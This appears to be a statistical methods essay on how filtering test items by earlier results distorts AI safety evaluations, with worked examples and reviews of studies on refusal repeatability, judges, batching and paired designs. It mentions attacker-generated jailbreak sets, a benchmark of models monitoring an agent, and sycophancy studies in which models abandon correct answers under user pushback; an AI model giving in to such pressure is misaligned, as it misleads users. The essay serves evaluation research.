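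Even with the new baseline, the items are not neutral between models, since they were chosen because Opus 5 had refused them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered them 58.8 percent of the time when asked directly, about twice as often as Opus 5, but a set chosen for GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals could have produced a different result. Jordan's main results avoid this problem by comparing each model with its own baseline.

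Jordan also calculated how much improvement to expect from luck. In a separate experiment, Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered over four tries, and rewrote each to ask for an explanation instead of usable content. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four new tries. The rewriting clearly worked, but Jordan estimated from the original results that about 29 requests, or one in nine, would have been answered every time and appeared fixed even if the rewriting had done nothing.

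Such mixed results were fairly uncommon among refused requests. Jordan took the benchmark requests that a model had refused once, excluding the most harmful, and tried each four more times. Between 1.9 and 15.0 percent got mixed results, depending on the model. That count leaves out requests that the model answered on all four new tries, whose first refusals probably owed the most to luck.

### Tests built from past failures

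Selection on failure usually happens while a developer is building a test. Because models were scoring near the top of its earlier tests, OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks in the GPT-6 Astra system card from difficult conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. It cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. Building a test this way is sensible for finding problems and tracking whether they have been fixed, but it is a poor way to measure how much safer a new model is overall.

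In the running example, model A fails 100 of 1,000 items on its first run, and a developer makes those 100 into a test. When A runs again, it passes about 45 of them, so its score seems to improve from zero to 45 percent even though the model has not changed. Model B from the earlier comparison, which is just as safe overall (with an r of 0.6), has an expected score of μ(1 − rρ), or 63 percent, on the same 100 items. Selecting the items that A failed therefore gives B an 18-point lead over A's second run.

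On the 900 items that A passed, B trails A's second run by only 2 points. Both gaps amount to 18 items, but 18 is a much larger share of 100 than of 900. So when models pass most of a test, a set of failed items exaggerates differences far more than a set of passed items.

How far this applies to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on whether Sol was one of the models whose failures OpenAI collected. OpenAI takes the comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models, which should remove most of the effect of luck. But if Sol's failures helped shape the set, it would still overrepresent Sol's lasting weaknesses.

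The static jailbreak set in the same system card was selected more deliberately. OpenAI told attacker models to write prompts that would defeat past GPT models, then ran Astra and two older models on a fixed set of these prompts. The older models refused less often, which OpenAI calls expected because the prompts were "intentionally adversarial and designed to jailbreak earlier models". Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show that Astra had not merely learned to resist one attacker's prompts, but the comparison is still biased against the older models. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test is less prone to this bias because its attackers adapt to the model being tested.

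A fixed set of past failures is most informative for comparing two models that played no part in the selection. If OpenAI froze the jailbreak set now and later ran two new models on it, neither would have an advantage from luck. One could still have a disadvantage if it shared more weaknesses with the older GPT models, as a closely related model might. A set of the old model's failures favors the new model, so if the new model still did worse than the old one, the result would be more convincing because selection could not be the reason.

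The same caution applies to tests of knowledge. Phan and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions. They tried submitted questions on leading models and rejected any the models could answer. This selection guaranteed low scores for those models, but the scores were not zero, partly because a model can guess correctly on a later run. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

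### An early study of the effect on rankings

Phang and colleagues studied this kind of filtering in 2021, when most language models were built for classification rather than conversation. They used each of their 18 models in turn as the filter, which they call the adversary, and scored all 18 on the items that remained.

Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder test sets. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45 percent.

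The extra penalty for a model that shared the adversary's pretrained base also changed the rankings. Such a model never rose, and it usually fell several places unless it was one of the weakest, which had no room to fall. Phang and colleagues saw a similar penalty in ANLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool a particular model. In the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance.

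Rankings of models that did not share the adversary's base also varied from one adversary to another. This variation may not reflect a bias toward particular models, because most scores on the hardest sets lay within about ten points of each other and a few examples could reorder the list. A ranking from a heavily filtered set is therefore unreliable even for models that had no part in the filtering.

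In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each validation example, and they agreed less often on the examples that survived filtering by stronger models. Some of these examples may have been difficult, while others were ambiguous or mislabelled. A safety test built from failures can have the same problem, because it can include borderline requests and safe responses that a judge wrongly marked as unsafe. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard the filtered set is.

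The table shows the direction of the bias for each kind of selection. "Negative" means the new model or condition looks less safe than it is, and "positive" means it looks safer.

| Selection rule | Comparison | Favored or penalized | Expected sign of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that A passed | A under a new condition, against its original 100 percent | New condition penalized | Negative |
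| Items that A passed | Model B, against a control re-run of A | A favored, B penalized | Negative for B |
| Items that A failed | A under a new condition, against its original zero | New condition favored | Positive |
| Items that A failed | Model B, against a control re-run of A | A penalized, B favored | Positive for B |
| Items that A passed | Models B and C, neither used in selection | The one more like A favored | Zero if both resemble A equally |
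| Items that A failed | Models B and C, neither used in selection | The one more like A penalized | Zero if both resemble A equally |
| All items, whatever the earlier result | Any two models or conditions | Neither | Zero |

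## Measuring how repeatable the results are

The size of a false decline depends on ρ, which an evaluator can estimate by running the unchanged condition at least twice on the full set of items. Each run needs its own random seed, and everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the prompts, the temperature and the judge. The runs must include the items the model tends to fail, because ρ describes the whole set before any filtering.

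### Running the same test twice

After two runs, the evaluator counts the flips, meaning the items whose grade differs between the runs. An item with pass probability p flips, in one direction or the other, with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all items, this comes to 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). If f is the share of items that flipped and μ is the average pass rate over both runs, then

ρ = 1 − f / (2μ(1 − μ))

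In the running example, 90 of the 1,000 items flip, so f is 0.09. With a μ of 0.9, the denominator is 0.18 and ρ is 0.5. The two runs agree on 91 percent of the items. They would agree on 82 percent even if every item had the same 0.9 pass probability, so 91 percent is only halfway from that baseline to full agreement.

The false decline can be small even when ρ is low. If a model passes 99 percent of items and 1 percent flip, ρ is again about 0.5, but the false decline is only half a percentage point. The false decline is (1 − μ)(1 − ρ), which equals f/(2μ), so it can be calculated without ρ. In the running example it is 0.09/1.8, or 5 points.

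Two runs of 1,000 items give fairly rough estimates. In the example, the 95 percent interval is about 0.4 to 0.6 for ρ and about 4 to 6 points for the false decline. With only 100 items, ρ could be from about 0.2 to 0.8.

More runs give a better estimate from the same items. If an item passes c of k runs, then c(k − c)/(k(k − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) for that item. The evaluator averages this over all items, divides by μ(1 − μ) and subtracts the result from 1 to get ρ. With two runs, this reduces to the formula above.

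### Kappa, the intraclass correlation and Spearman–Brown

Researchers in other fields use the same quantity under different names. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of grades agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa equals the estimate of ρ when both runs have the same pass rate. Otherwise the two differ slightly, because kappa's chance agreement is based on each run's own pass rate.

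Kappa can also measure agreement between two judges. The two judges in Larsen's study gave the same label to 89.1 percent of responses, but their kappa was only 0.62. Most of the responses were refusals, so judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71 percent of the time.

The intraclass correlation is the variance between items divided by the total variance, which also includes the variance between runs of the same item. For pass-or-fail grades, the variance between items is V and the total is μ(1 − μ), so the intraclass correlation is ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation beside accuracy. Readers could then calculate the false decline from these two numbers.

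The same paper argues that developers who replace a component of an AI agent should trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves. That rule could reject a good model. A model that passes every item with probability 0.99 has a ρ of 0 because the items do not differ, yet it is much safer than the model in the running example.

An intraclass correlation also depends on what the researcher compares. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates it across different set-ups of an agent on one task, so the result describes how well a single run distinguishes those set-ups. Using that result in the formula for the false decline would be a mistake, because the formula requires the variation across test items.

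The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an item's average score over k runs:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.5, the average of three runs has a reliability of 0.75, five runs give 0.83 and ten give 0.91. Averaging several runs is much better than using a single run for finding which items the model handles reliably. Under the beta distribution used earlier, the reliability of the five-run average, ρ₅, also gives the false decline for items that passed all five runs, which is 0.1 × (1 − 0.83), or 1.7 points, as before.

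### What repeated runs have found

Larsen's study is the most direct evidence on refusals. When Larsen pooled Llama 3.1 8B's responses across four temperatures, one response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5 percent of the time. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared one response with the majority of five, agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature 0, 95.1 percent at 0.3, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1.0.

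Measuring how often a single run agrees with the majority makes results look more repeatable than they are. If a model refuses a prompt 60 percent of the time, a single run matches the majority in 60 percent of cases, but two runs match each other in only 52 percent. The single run is also one of the runs used to determine the majority, which raises agreement further.

Two averages that Larsen gives for all four models are a better guide to f. At temperature 0, 7.8 percent of prompts received more than one label over five seeds, and on average 97.7 percent of a prompt's responses had its most common label. At temperature 1.0, the figures were 19.4 and 94.2 percent. These averages imply that two runs of the same prompt got different labels about 4 percent of the time at temperature 0 and about 10 percent at 1.0. Both rates would be lower with pass-or-fail grades.

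The share of items that flip at least once is a different measure from f, and it grows with the number of runs. In the running example, 9 percent of items flip in two runs, about 19 percent in five and about 25 percent in ten, even though the model is the same.

Results can be far steadier than this. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that require calling the right software function with the right arguments, running each task ten times at temperature 0. Only 0.7 percent of tasks flipped for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average correlations between runs, which are direct estimates of ρ, were 0.997, 0.966 and 0.961 respectively.

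Chen and colleagues also made small changes to the prompts that kept their meaning, such as removing extra spaces or adding a generic instruction to use the tools. They report that these changes produced a spread 11 to 58 times larger than re-running did. But the two spreads aren't directly comparable, because the one for rewording describes changes on single tasks, while the one for re-runs describes changes in the total score, where gains and losses largely cancel.

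The paper's appendix gives the re-run spread for single tasks. Comparing this with the single-task spread between wordings lowers the ratio of wording spread to re-run spread to about 4.5 for Llama 8B, 1.0 for Llama 70B and 1.7 for Gemini. Squaring a single-task spread gives roughly the share of tasks that flip. For the three models in that order, about 0.1, 1.0 and 1.2 percent of tasks flipped between two re-runs, and typically 2.7, 1.0 and 3.4 percent flipped between two wordings. Reliability across wordings was therefore about 0.93, 0.97 and 0.89.

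Rewording still mattered for two of the three models, even though these changes were much milder than a real paraphrase. If the new condition involves rewritten prompts, the evaluator should therefore estimate ρ from runs that use different neutral wordings.

Without a re-run, an evaluator can easily mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of the wording. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) studied how the order of the options in a multiple-choice question affects a model's answer. They asked three closed OpenAI models the same questions with the options in four different orders, and also repeated the questions with the options in the original order.

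| Model | Changed answer when asked again | Changed answer when options were reordered | Changed at least once over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Most of the instability shown for GPT-6 Luna in the last column also appears when the options stay in the same order, so that column alone could make Luna look more sensitive to option order than it is. Still, only for Luna did reordering the options change clearly more answers than repeating the question. These figures count any change of answer, including from one wrong option to another, so the share of questions that flipped between right and wrong may be smaller.

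A stable total score is weak evidence that individual items are stable. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can monitor another AI agent and interrupt it before it causes harm. To check their results, the researchers ran seven open models eight times each on 1,139 recorded sequences of agent actions, at temperature 0.7. The standard deviation of the total scores was usually about half a point and never more than 1.22 points. They concluded that run-to-run variability was small, but these figures support that conclusion only for the total scores.

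If items vary independently and a fraction f of them flip between two runs, the total score over n items has a variance of f/(2n). In the running example, where 9 percent of items flip, the standard deviation of the total is 0.67 points. By the same formula, a standard deviation of half a point over 1,139 sequences implies that about 6 percent of them change grade between two runs. The largest value, 1.22 points, would imply about a third, but it is the highest of 35 estimates and is probably too high by chance. Eight runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and totals don't show which sequences changed.

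### Why the studies disagree

Using f for all the studies makes them easier to compare. The figures below are calculated from other statistics in the papers, except for those of Ok and colleagues.

| Study | Test | Items that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Harmful requests, temperature 0 | about 4% |
| Larsen | Harmful requests, temperature 1.0 | about 10% |
| Chen and colleagues | Function calls, temperature 0 | 0.1–1.2% |
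| Ok and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | 1.7–16.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Monitoring an agent, temperature 0.7 | very roughly 6% |

Larsen's results show that temperature explains some of the range, but the share of borderline items is another cause. Of the 150 function-calling tasks, Llama 3.1 8B always got 107 right and always got 42 wrong, so only one result varied. Harmful requests include more borderline cases. Within each of Larsen's models, prompts that the model complied with more often had less stable labels, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70.

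Repeatability also depends on the model. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers about ten times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol on the same questions, although both come from the same company. Finally, the studies graded answers differently. Larsen's judge assigned one of three labels to free text, while Chen and colleagues used a program that checked each function call against a list of accepted answers.

An evaluator therefore has to measure ρ for the model, test and settings in use, rather than borrow a value from another study.

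### Flips that come from the judge

An evaluator can measure how many flips come from randomness in the judge's grading by having the judge grade each stored response twice. If 9 percent of items flip between fresh runs and 2 percent flip when the judge regrades the same responses, grading accounts for 2 of the 9 points and differences between the responses account for the other 7.

Regrading does not catch errors that depend on a response's wording. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, used an automatic scorer to look for refusals that changed when a server handled several requests at once. A reviewer read 63 of the cases where the score had changed and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the scorer had missed one of the refusals. The review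 lowered the estimated rate of real changes to about 0.16 percent of cases. Only one person did the review, so that figure is uncertain.

If the evaluator uses the same scorer to filter and retest the items, ρ should still include the false flips, because the scorer will make the same kinds of mistakes both times. But false flips are not evidence that the model has become less safe. Evaluators can often read every flipped item, as in the running example, which has only 90.

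A judge can be repeatable without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of the 14, at 0.992, but it changed its verdict on 18.9 percent of items when the two answers were swapped. On a harder benchmark, its reliability was 0.979 and it changed its verdict on 36.7 percent of items. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can repeat the same mistakes every time. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

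*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models as judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found that they often judged the same input differently. If the evaluator changes judges between the two runs, the estimate of ρ will include these disagreements.

### Flips that come from the server

Companies that run language models usually process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded total. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

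Kadadekar tested this explanation on 55 cases whose scores had already changed under different batch conditions. With standard software, 22 changed again. With software that does its arithmetic in the same order regardless of the batch, none did, and the text of every response stayed the same. Regression to the mean can account for the fall from 55 to 22, but the difference between 22 with standard software and zero with the fixed-order software strongly supports the explanation for these cases.

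The effect was small in most of the 15 models. The share of safety labels that changed with the batch ranged from zero to 2.39 percent. Models whose text changed more often also had more changes in their safety labels (correlation 0.91), so comparing the text of two runs is a quick first check. Most of the models had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

Batch effects may also favour one direction. In the 15-model test, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that varied which other requests were in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance. When the condition is unchanged, label changes should be about equal in both directions, so a difference in how the server batches requests can have the same effect as a real change in condition.

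### Mistakes that distort the estimate

Reusing a seed makes results look more repeatable than they are. If the software makes the same random draws in both runs, hardly any items flip and ρ is close to 1, so the evaluator expects almost no false decline. When the new condition changes the prompt, the same draws can lead to different text. Chance flips that the shared seed had suppressed then show up as failures, which the evaluator may attribute to the new condition.

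Cached answers have the same effect, because the second run returns stored responses from the first. At temperatures above 0, long responses that match word for word suggest a cache or a reused seed. Matching short refusals are weaker evidence, since a model may use the same stock phrase every time.

A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. When Larsen ran each prompt five times at that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4 percent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6 percent. Most of the differences did not change the label, but an evaluator has to run the test again to know that. Some evaluators skip the second run because they assume that temperature 0 always gives the same output. Sun and colleagues used temperature 0 to make their main results deterministic.

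An unannounced model update between the two runs usually makes the estimate of ρ too low, because real changes add to the flips. The evaluator may then dismiss a later, real regression as chance. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by recording the model name that the provider returned with every response and stopping the experiment if the name changed. This check misses any update the provider makes without changing the name.

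The direction of the flips is another check. If 90 items flip between runs of an unchanged condition, a split more uneven than about 55 to 35 would be unusual and would suggest that something changed.

Runs made close together may share temporary server conditions, even with different seeds. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated responses as independent but calls this an approximation, and warns that shared conditions can make the estimates look more certain than they are. If the old and new conditions will be tested weeks apart, two baseline runs within the same hour could miss some of the variation that affects the comparison. Spreading the baseline runs over several days would capture more of this variation but would also give the provider more time to change the model.

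## Designing the comparison: full item sets, control re-runs and repeated samples

The most reliable design is to run every item under both the old and the new condition and count the changes in both directions. In the 1,000-item example, where an update multiplies every pass probability by 0.95, we expect about 88 items to go from pass to fail and about 43 to go from fail to pass. The net loss is 45 items, or 4.5 points, which is the real decline on the full set. Many of the changes are chance flips, but on average these cancel in the difference.

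If L items are lost and G are gained out of N, the standard error of the net change, meaning the typical size of its error, is

√(L + G − (L − G)²/N) / N

Here it is 1.1 points. It would be 1.5 points if the evaluator compared only the two pass rates and ignored that both models answered the same items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the item-by-item comparison a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra data.

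### Three runs when filtering is necessary

Some questions are only about items the model passed, such as how often an attack breaks a refusal. The evaluator then needs three separate runs:

1. Run all the items under the old condition and keep the ones that pass.
2. Run the kept items again under the old condition, as a control.
3. Run the kept items under the new condition.

The real decline is the second run's pass rate minus the third run's. The calculation leaves out the first run's score of 100 percent.

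In the example, about 855 of the 900 kept items pass the control re-run and about 812 pass after the update. The difference of 4.75 percentage points is the real decline, which excludes the false 5-point drop seen in the control re-run.

The evaluator should keep the items that fail the control re-run, because dropping them would make the control a second round of selection. Under the beta distribution used earlier, the remaining items would still show a false decline of 3.3 points on a third run. If that run uses a different model, the old model's particular strengths still bias the comparison.

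When 90 percent of items pass the first run, filtering out the failures saves little money and can cost more than running the full set. Running all 1,000 items under both conditions takes 2,000 responses. The three-run design takes 2,800, because it removes only 100 responses from the new condition and adds 900 for the control re-run. It is cheaper only if the new condition costs more than nine times as much per item as a plain run. Even if the new condition costs 50 times as much, as a long automated attack might, the saving is only 8 percent.

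| Design | Responses | Expected decline | Standard error | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, both conditions | 2,000 | 4.5 points | 1.1 | Real decline on the full set |
| Three runs with a control | 2,800 | 4.75 points | 1.1 | Real decline on the kept items |
| Random half of the items, both conditions | 1,000 | 4.5 points | 1.6 | Real decline on the full set |
| Kept items with no control | 1,900 | 9.75 points | 1.0 | Real and false decline combined |

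The design without a control has the smallest standard error, but only because a standard error does not include bias.

### Testing fewer items without filtering on results

An evaluator who cannot test every item can test a random sample under both conditions. Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of items from each category of harm, ensures that small categories are represented. If the sample over-represents a category, the evaluator has to weight the results back to the original proportions. The evaluator can also stratify by first-run result, drawing from both passes and failures, as in Cohen's remedy for Dr. X. But keeping only the items the model first passed gives the failed items no chance of being sampled, and weighting cannot correct for that.

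Another way to save money is to use other models' results to find the most informative items. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing. In the version they used, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's overall safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. An item is most informative when a is large and the model has about an even chance of passing.

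Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models, used the others to choose a small set of items, and checked whether that set ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, a fixed set of 0.2 percent of the items gave a rank correlation of about 0.9. But on HarmBench, 17 items picked at random ranked the models about as well as 17 chosen deliberately. On SafetyBench, random selection needed about 556 of the 11,435 items to reach a correlation of 0.9, fewer than any other method.

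If the old model is not among those used to choose the items, its chance results cannot bias the choice. But a small set that ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark may not have the same failure rates. Items on which models disagree may show a larger decline than the full benchmark would. Spagliardi and colleagues also discarded items on which nearly all the models used for selection behaved the same way. If an update made a model comply with a request that every earlier model had refused, a set built this way would miss the change.

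They also tested an adaptive method, which picks each item based on the model's previous answers. It usually needs fewer items, but it gives different items to different models, so an evaluator can't count flips. A fixed set is therefore better for comparing versions, perhaps as a quick check between full tests.

### Repeating the prompt or rewording it

A control run can repeat the original prompts exactly or reword them harmlessly. Exact repetition measures how much results vary through sampling and grading alone, while harmless rewording also captures the model's general sensitivity to wording. Exact repetition is the right control when the model changes and the prompts stay the same. If the new condition rewrites the prompts, exact repetition can show that the rewriting had an effect, but a harmless rewording is needed to show that the effect came from the feature being tested, such as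 a disguise.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much the choice of comparison can matter. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. It changed 14.1 percent when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrased version, the first result might have looked like gender bias.

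Yang and colleagues' main experiment used 100 patient descriptions and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. The researchers made four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding expressive language. For each edit, they also had a language model write a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. The sizes had to match because larger paraphrases flipped more answers. On one question, the smaller Llama's flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent.

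Comparing the 24 combinations of edit, question and model with the paraphrases on five measures of change took 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for expressive language on the smaller model. Yang and colleagues then used exact repetition as the control, drawing ten answers to every prompt at temperature 0.7. Fourteen of the 24 combinations showed more change than repetition did, and 12 of those 14 had shown no significant effect against the paraphrases.

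Part of that difference may be statistical, since the paraphrase test was also more demanding. With only 100 descriptions, it could have missed small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect. But the test can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's.

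A subtler effect also remained after controlling for paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than with paraphrases, because most answers were too one-sided for a shift of that size to reverse them. Pass-or-fail grades can hide small changes for the same reason. In a separate test on 70 decision scenarios, none of 14 changes to a person's age, race or gender had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, although some raw effects were as large as one log-odds unit.

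For a filtered safety test, a rewording control also detects passes that depended on lucky wording. In the earlier example of software that always gives the same output, repeating the 900 kept items exactly produces no failures, but harmlessly rewording them produces about 45. Without the control, the evaluator would attribute those failures to the new condition. They still matter because real users word requests in many ways, but they are not evidence that an attack or disguise works.

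### Pushback in a conversation

Tests with several turns need a control for the extra turn, since a model may change its answer when asked again even if nobody has objected. Huang and Zhang (2026) built such a control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to the user. They replayed a model's earlier answer word for word in a new conversation, added a line such as "I don't think your answer is right", and asked for a final answer. The control omitted only that line. The effect of the line is the flip rate (how often the answer changes) with it minus the flip rate without it. The study made about 760,000 replays with eleven models, and many of the replays used 240 short moral scenarios.

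Huang and Zhang first asked each model about every scenario 21 times to see how close its answers came to an even split between the two options. A fairly confident opposing opinion from the user had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios near an even split than on those where all 21 answers agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average effect was 25.5 points across all scenarios but 91.7 points on the ten closest to an even split.

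There were so many unanimous scenarios that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most. Even when all 21 answers to a scenario match, the model could still have a 13 percent chance of giving the other answer.

A flip rate therefore depends on how many borderline items the test contains, and that number may differ between two models' sets of passed items. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, address this by comparing models on answers with equal leads over a wrong alternative. For each multiple-choice question that a model got right on its own, they used its token probabilities to measure how far the right answer led a particular wrong one. A user's suggestion of the wrong answer can succeed only if it shifts the probabilities by at least that lead. Models trained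 as assistants had larger leads than the base models they came from. In single-turn tests they flipped less often, even though the suggestions shifted their probabilities at least as much.

A control re-run without the user's pushback does not correct for a lucky first answer. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that a model had given in only a minority of tries, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models. These answers flipped almost regardless of what the user said, and they conclude that the models were mostly returning to their usual answer. Without a user message, the models tended to keep the replayed answer, so subtracting the control's flip rate does not remove the effect. An evaluator who replays a lucky refusal and then applies pressure could therefore mistake regression to the mean for weakness under pressure. Sampling several first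 answers to each item would show which refusals are typical of the model.

Keeping only passed items also hides the cases where pushback helps. On arithmetic problems with known answers, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, and it often redid the calculation first. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly showed no new working. A single overall flip rate would not distinguish these behaviours. A test limited to problems the models first got right would leave out Sonnet's corrections and count only the right answers it gave up.

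### More items or more repeats

An evaluator with money left over can add items or run the existing ones again. Miller's formula for the uncertainty of a difference shows which is better. With k runs of each item under each condition, and only a small change between the conditions, the variance of the average difference is about

[Var(change) + 2E[p(1 − p)]/k] / N

Var(change) is the variance, from item to item, of the real change in pass probability. E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single run due to chance, which is 0.045 in the running example. If the model has not changed at all, the standard error over 1,000 items is 0.95 points with one run per condition and 0.42 points with five. (After the 0.95 update it is slightly larger, at 1.1 and 0.5 points, because items that used to pass every time now fail one run in 20.)

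A test at the usual 5 percent significance level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a decline of about 2.8 standard errors. Going from one run to five therefore lowers the smallest decline the test can detect that reliably from about 2.7 points to 1.2.

Five runs of 1,000 items require the same number of responses as one run of 5,000 items, and the two designs are equally precise if every item changes by the same amount. Real changes usually differ between items, and repeats cannot average out those differences. With a standard deviation of 14 points between items' changes, the standard error would be 0.61 points for 1,000 items run five times and 0.47 points for 5,000 items run once. When new items of the same kind are free, they are always at least as good as repeats.

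But someone has to write and check new safety items. If one item costs c times as much as running it once under both conditions, the most efficient number of repeats is

k = √(c × 2E[p(1 − p)] / Var(change))

If c is 10 and the standard deviation is still 14 points, k is about 7. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar rule for measuring a single model's score.

Repeated samples are much less useful for estimating a single model's score than for estimating the difference between two models. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by only 14 percent in the median case and 23 percent at most, because most of the uncertainty came from which problems were in the test. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. The smallest significant difference was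 11 points when Wang treated the two models' results as separate samples, 8 points when Wang compared them problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 points when Wang also averaged each model's answers over many runs.

These findings are compatible because the difficulty of a problem that is hard for both models largely cancels out when we subtract their scores. More of the remaining uncertainty then comes from chance, which repeats can reduce. Wang's data all concern correct answers, so chance may account for a different share of the uncertainty in refusals. Repeats also have a limited benefit when changes vary a lot between items. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and by the same formula unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

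Once the evaluator has used every available item, varying the wording of the prompts may help more than repeating them exactly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) simulated ways to spend a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It recommended adding more items first and then more wordings of the prompt. A plan with one wording and one run per item stopped improving when the items ran out.

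A few repeats are worthwhile even on a tight budget, because running each item only once gives no estimate of ρ. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, ran 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. In 15 of 16 model configurations, these 1,100 outputs gave a narrower confidence interval on average than 1,100 outputs chosen uniformly at random from all the planned runs. The median reduction in width was 30.6 percent. They chose the repeats before seeing any results. If an evaluator repeated only the failures and replaced the old results with the new ones, the score would rise through luck alone.

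Related items provide less information than the same number of independent items. If a test has groups of m related items, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent items, a formula that *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) takes from survey sampling. For example, if 1,000 prompts consist of 100 harmful requests in ten wordings each, and r is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 270 independent prompts. For a comparison between conditions, r is the correlation between the items' changes in score, not their scores.

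Sample-size calculators can also give too low a number. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in which the user adjusts for both models answering the same items but starts from a formula that includes the variance of one model instead of two. The result is half the number of items required, which is about 1,028 in the paper's example.

### Keeping everything else the same

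The same version of the same judge should grade both conditions, preferably in one shuffled batch that hides which condition produced each response. Every item should get the same number of attempts under both conditions. If an attack gets ten tries and a plain request gets one, part of the attack's higher success rate will come from the extra tries. Both conditions should also allow the same number of retries after a timeout or an unreadable answer.

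Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake unless the model will also run at that temperature for users. Miller warns that it can change both a model's average score and the differences between items. A model that refuses a request 60 percent of the time at its normal setting may refuse it every time at temperature 0, and the test would then miss a failure that users would see 40 percent of the time.

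The evaluator should alternate between the old and new conditions so that any change at the provider affects both. Huang and Zhang found little drift overall when they sent the same prompts again a month later. But for one of the opposing opinions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's result was 29 points lower when they repeated identical prompts, and they had to collect that data again. Providers also retire old models, which makes a control re-run impossible. An evaluator who saved several earlier runs may be able to use one as the control.

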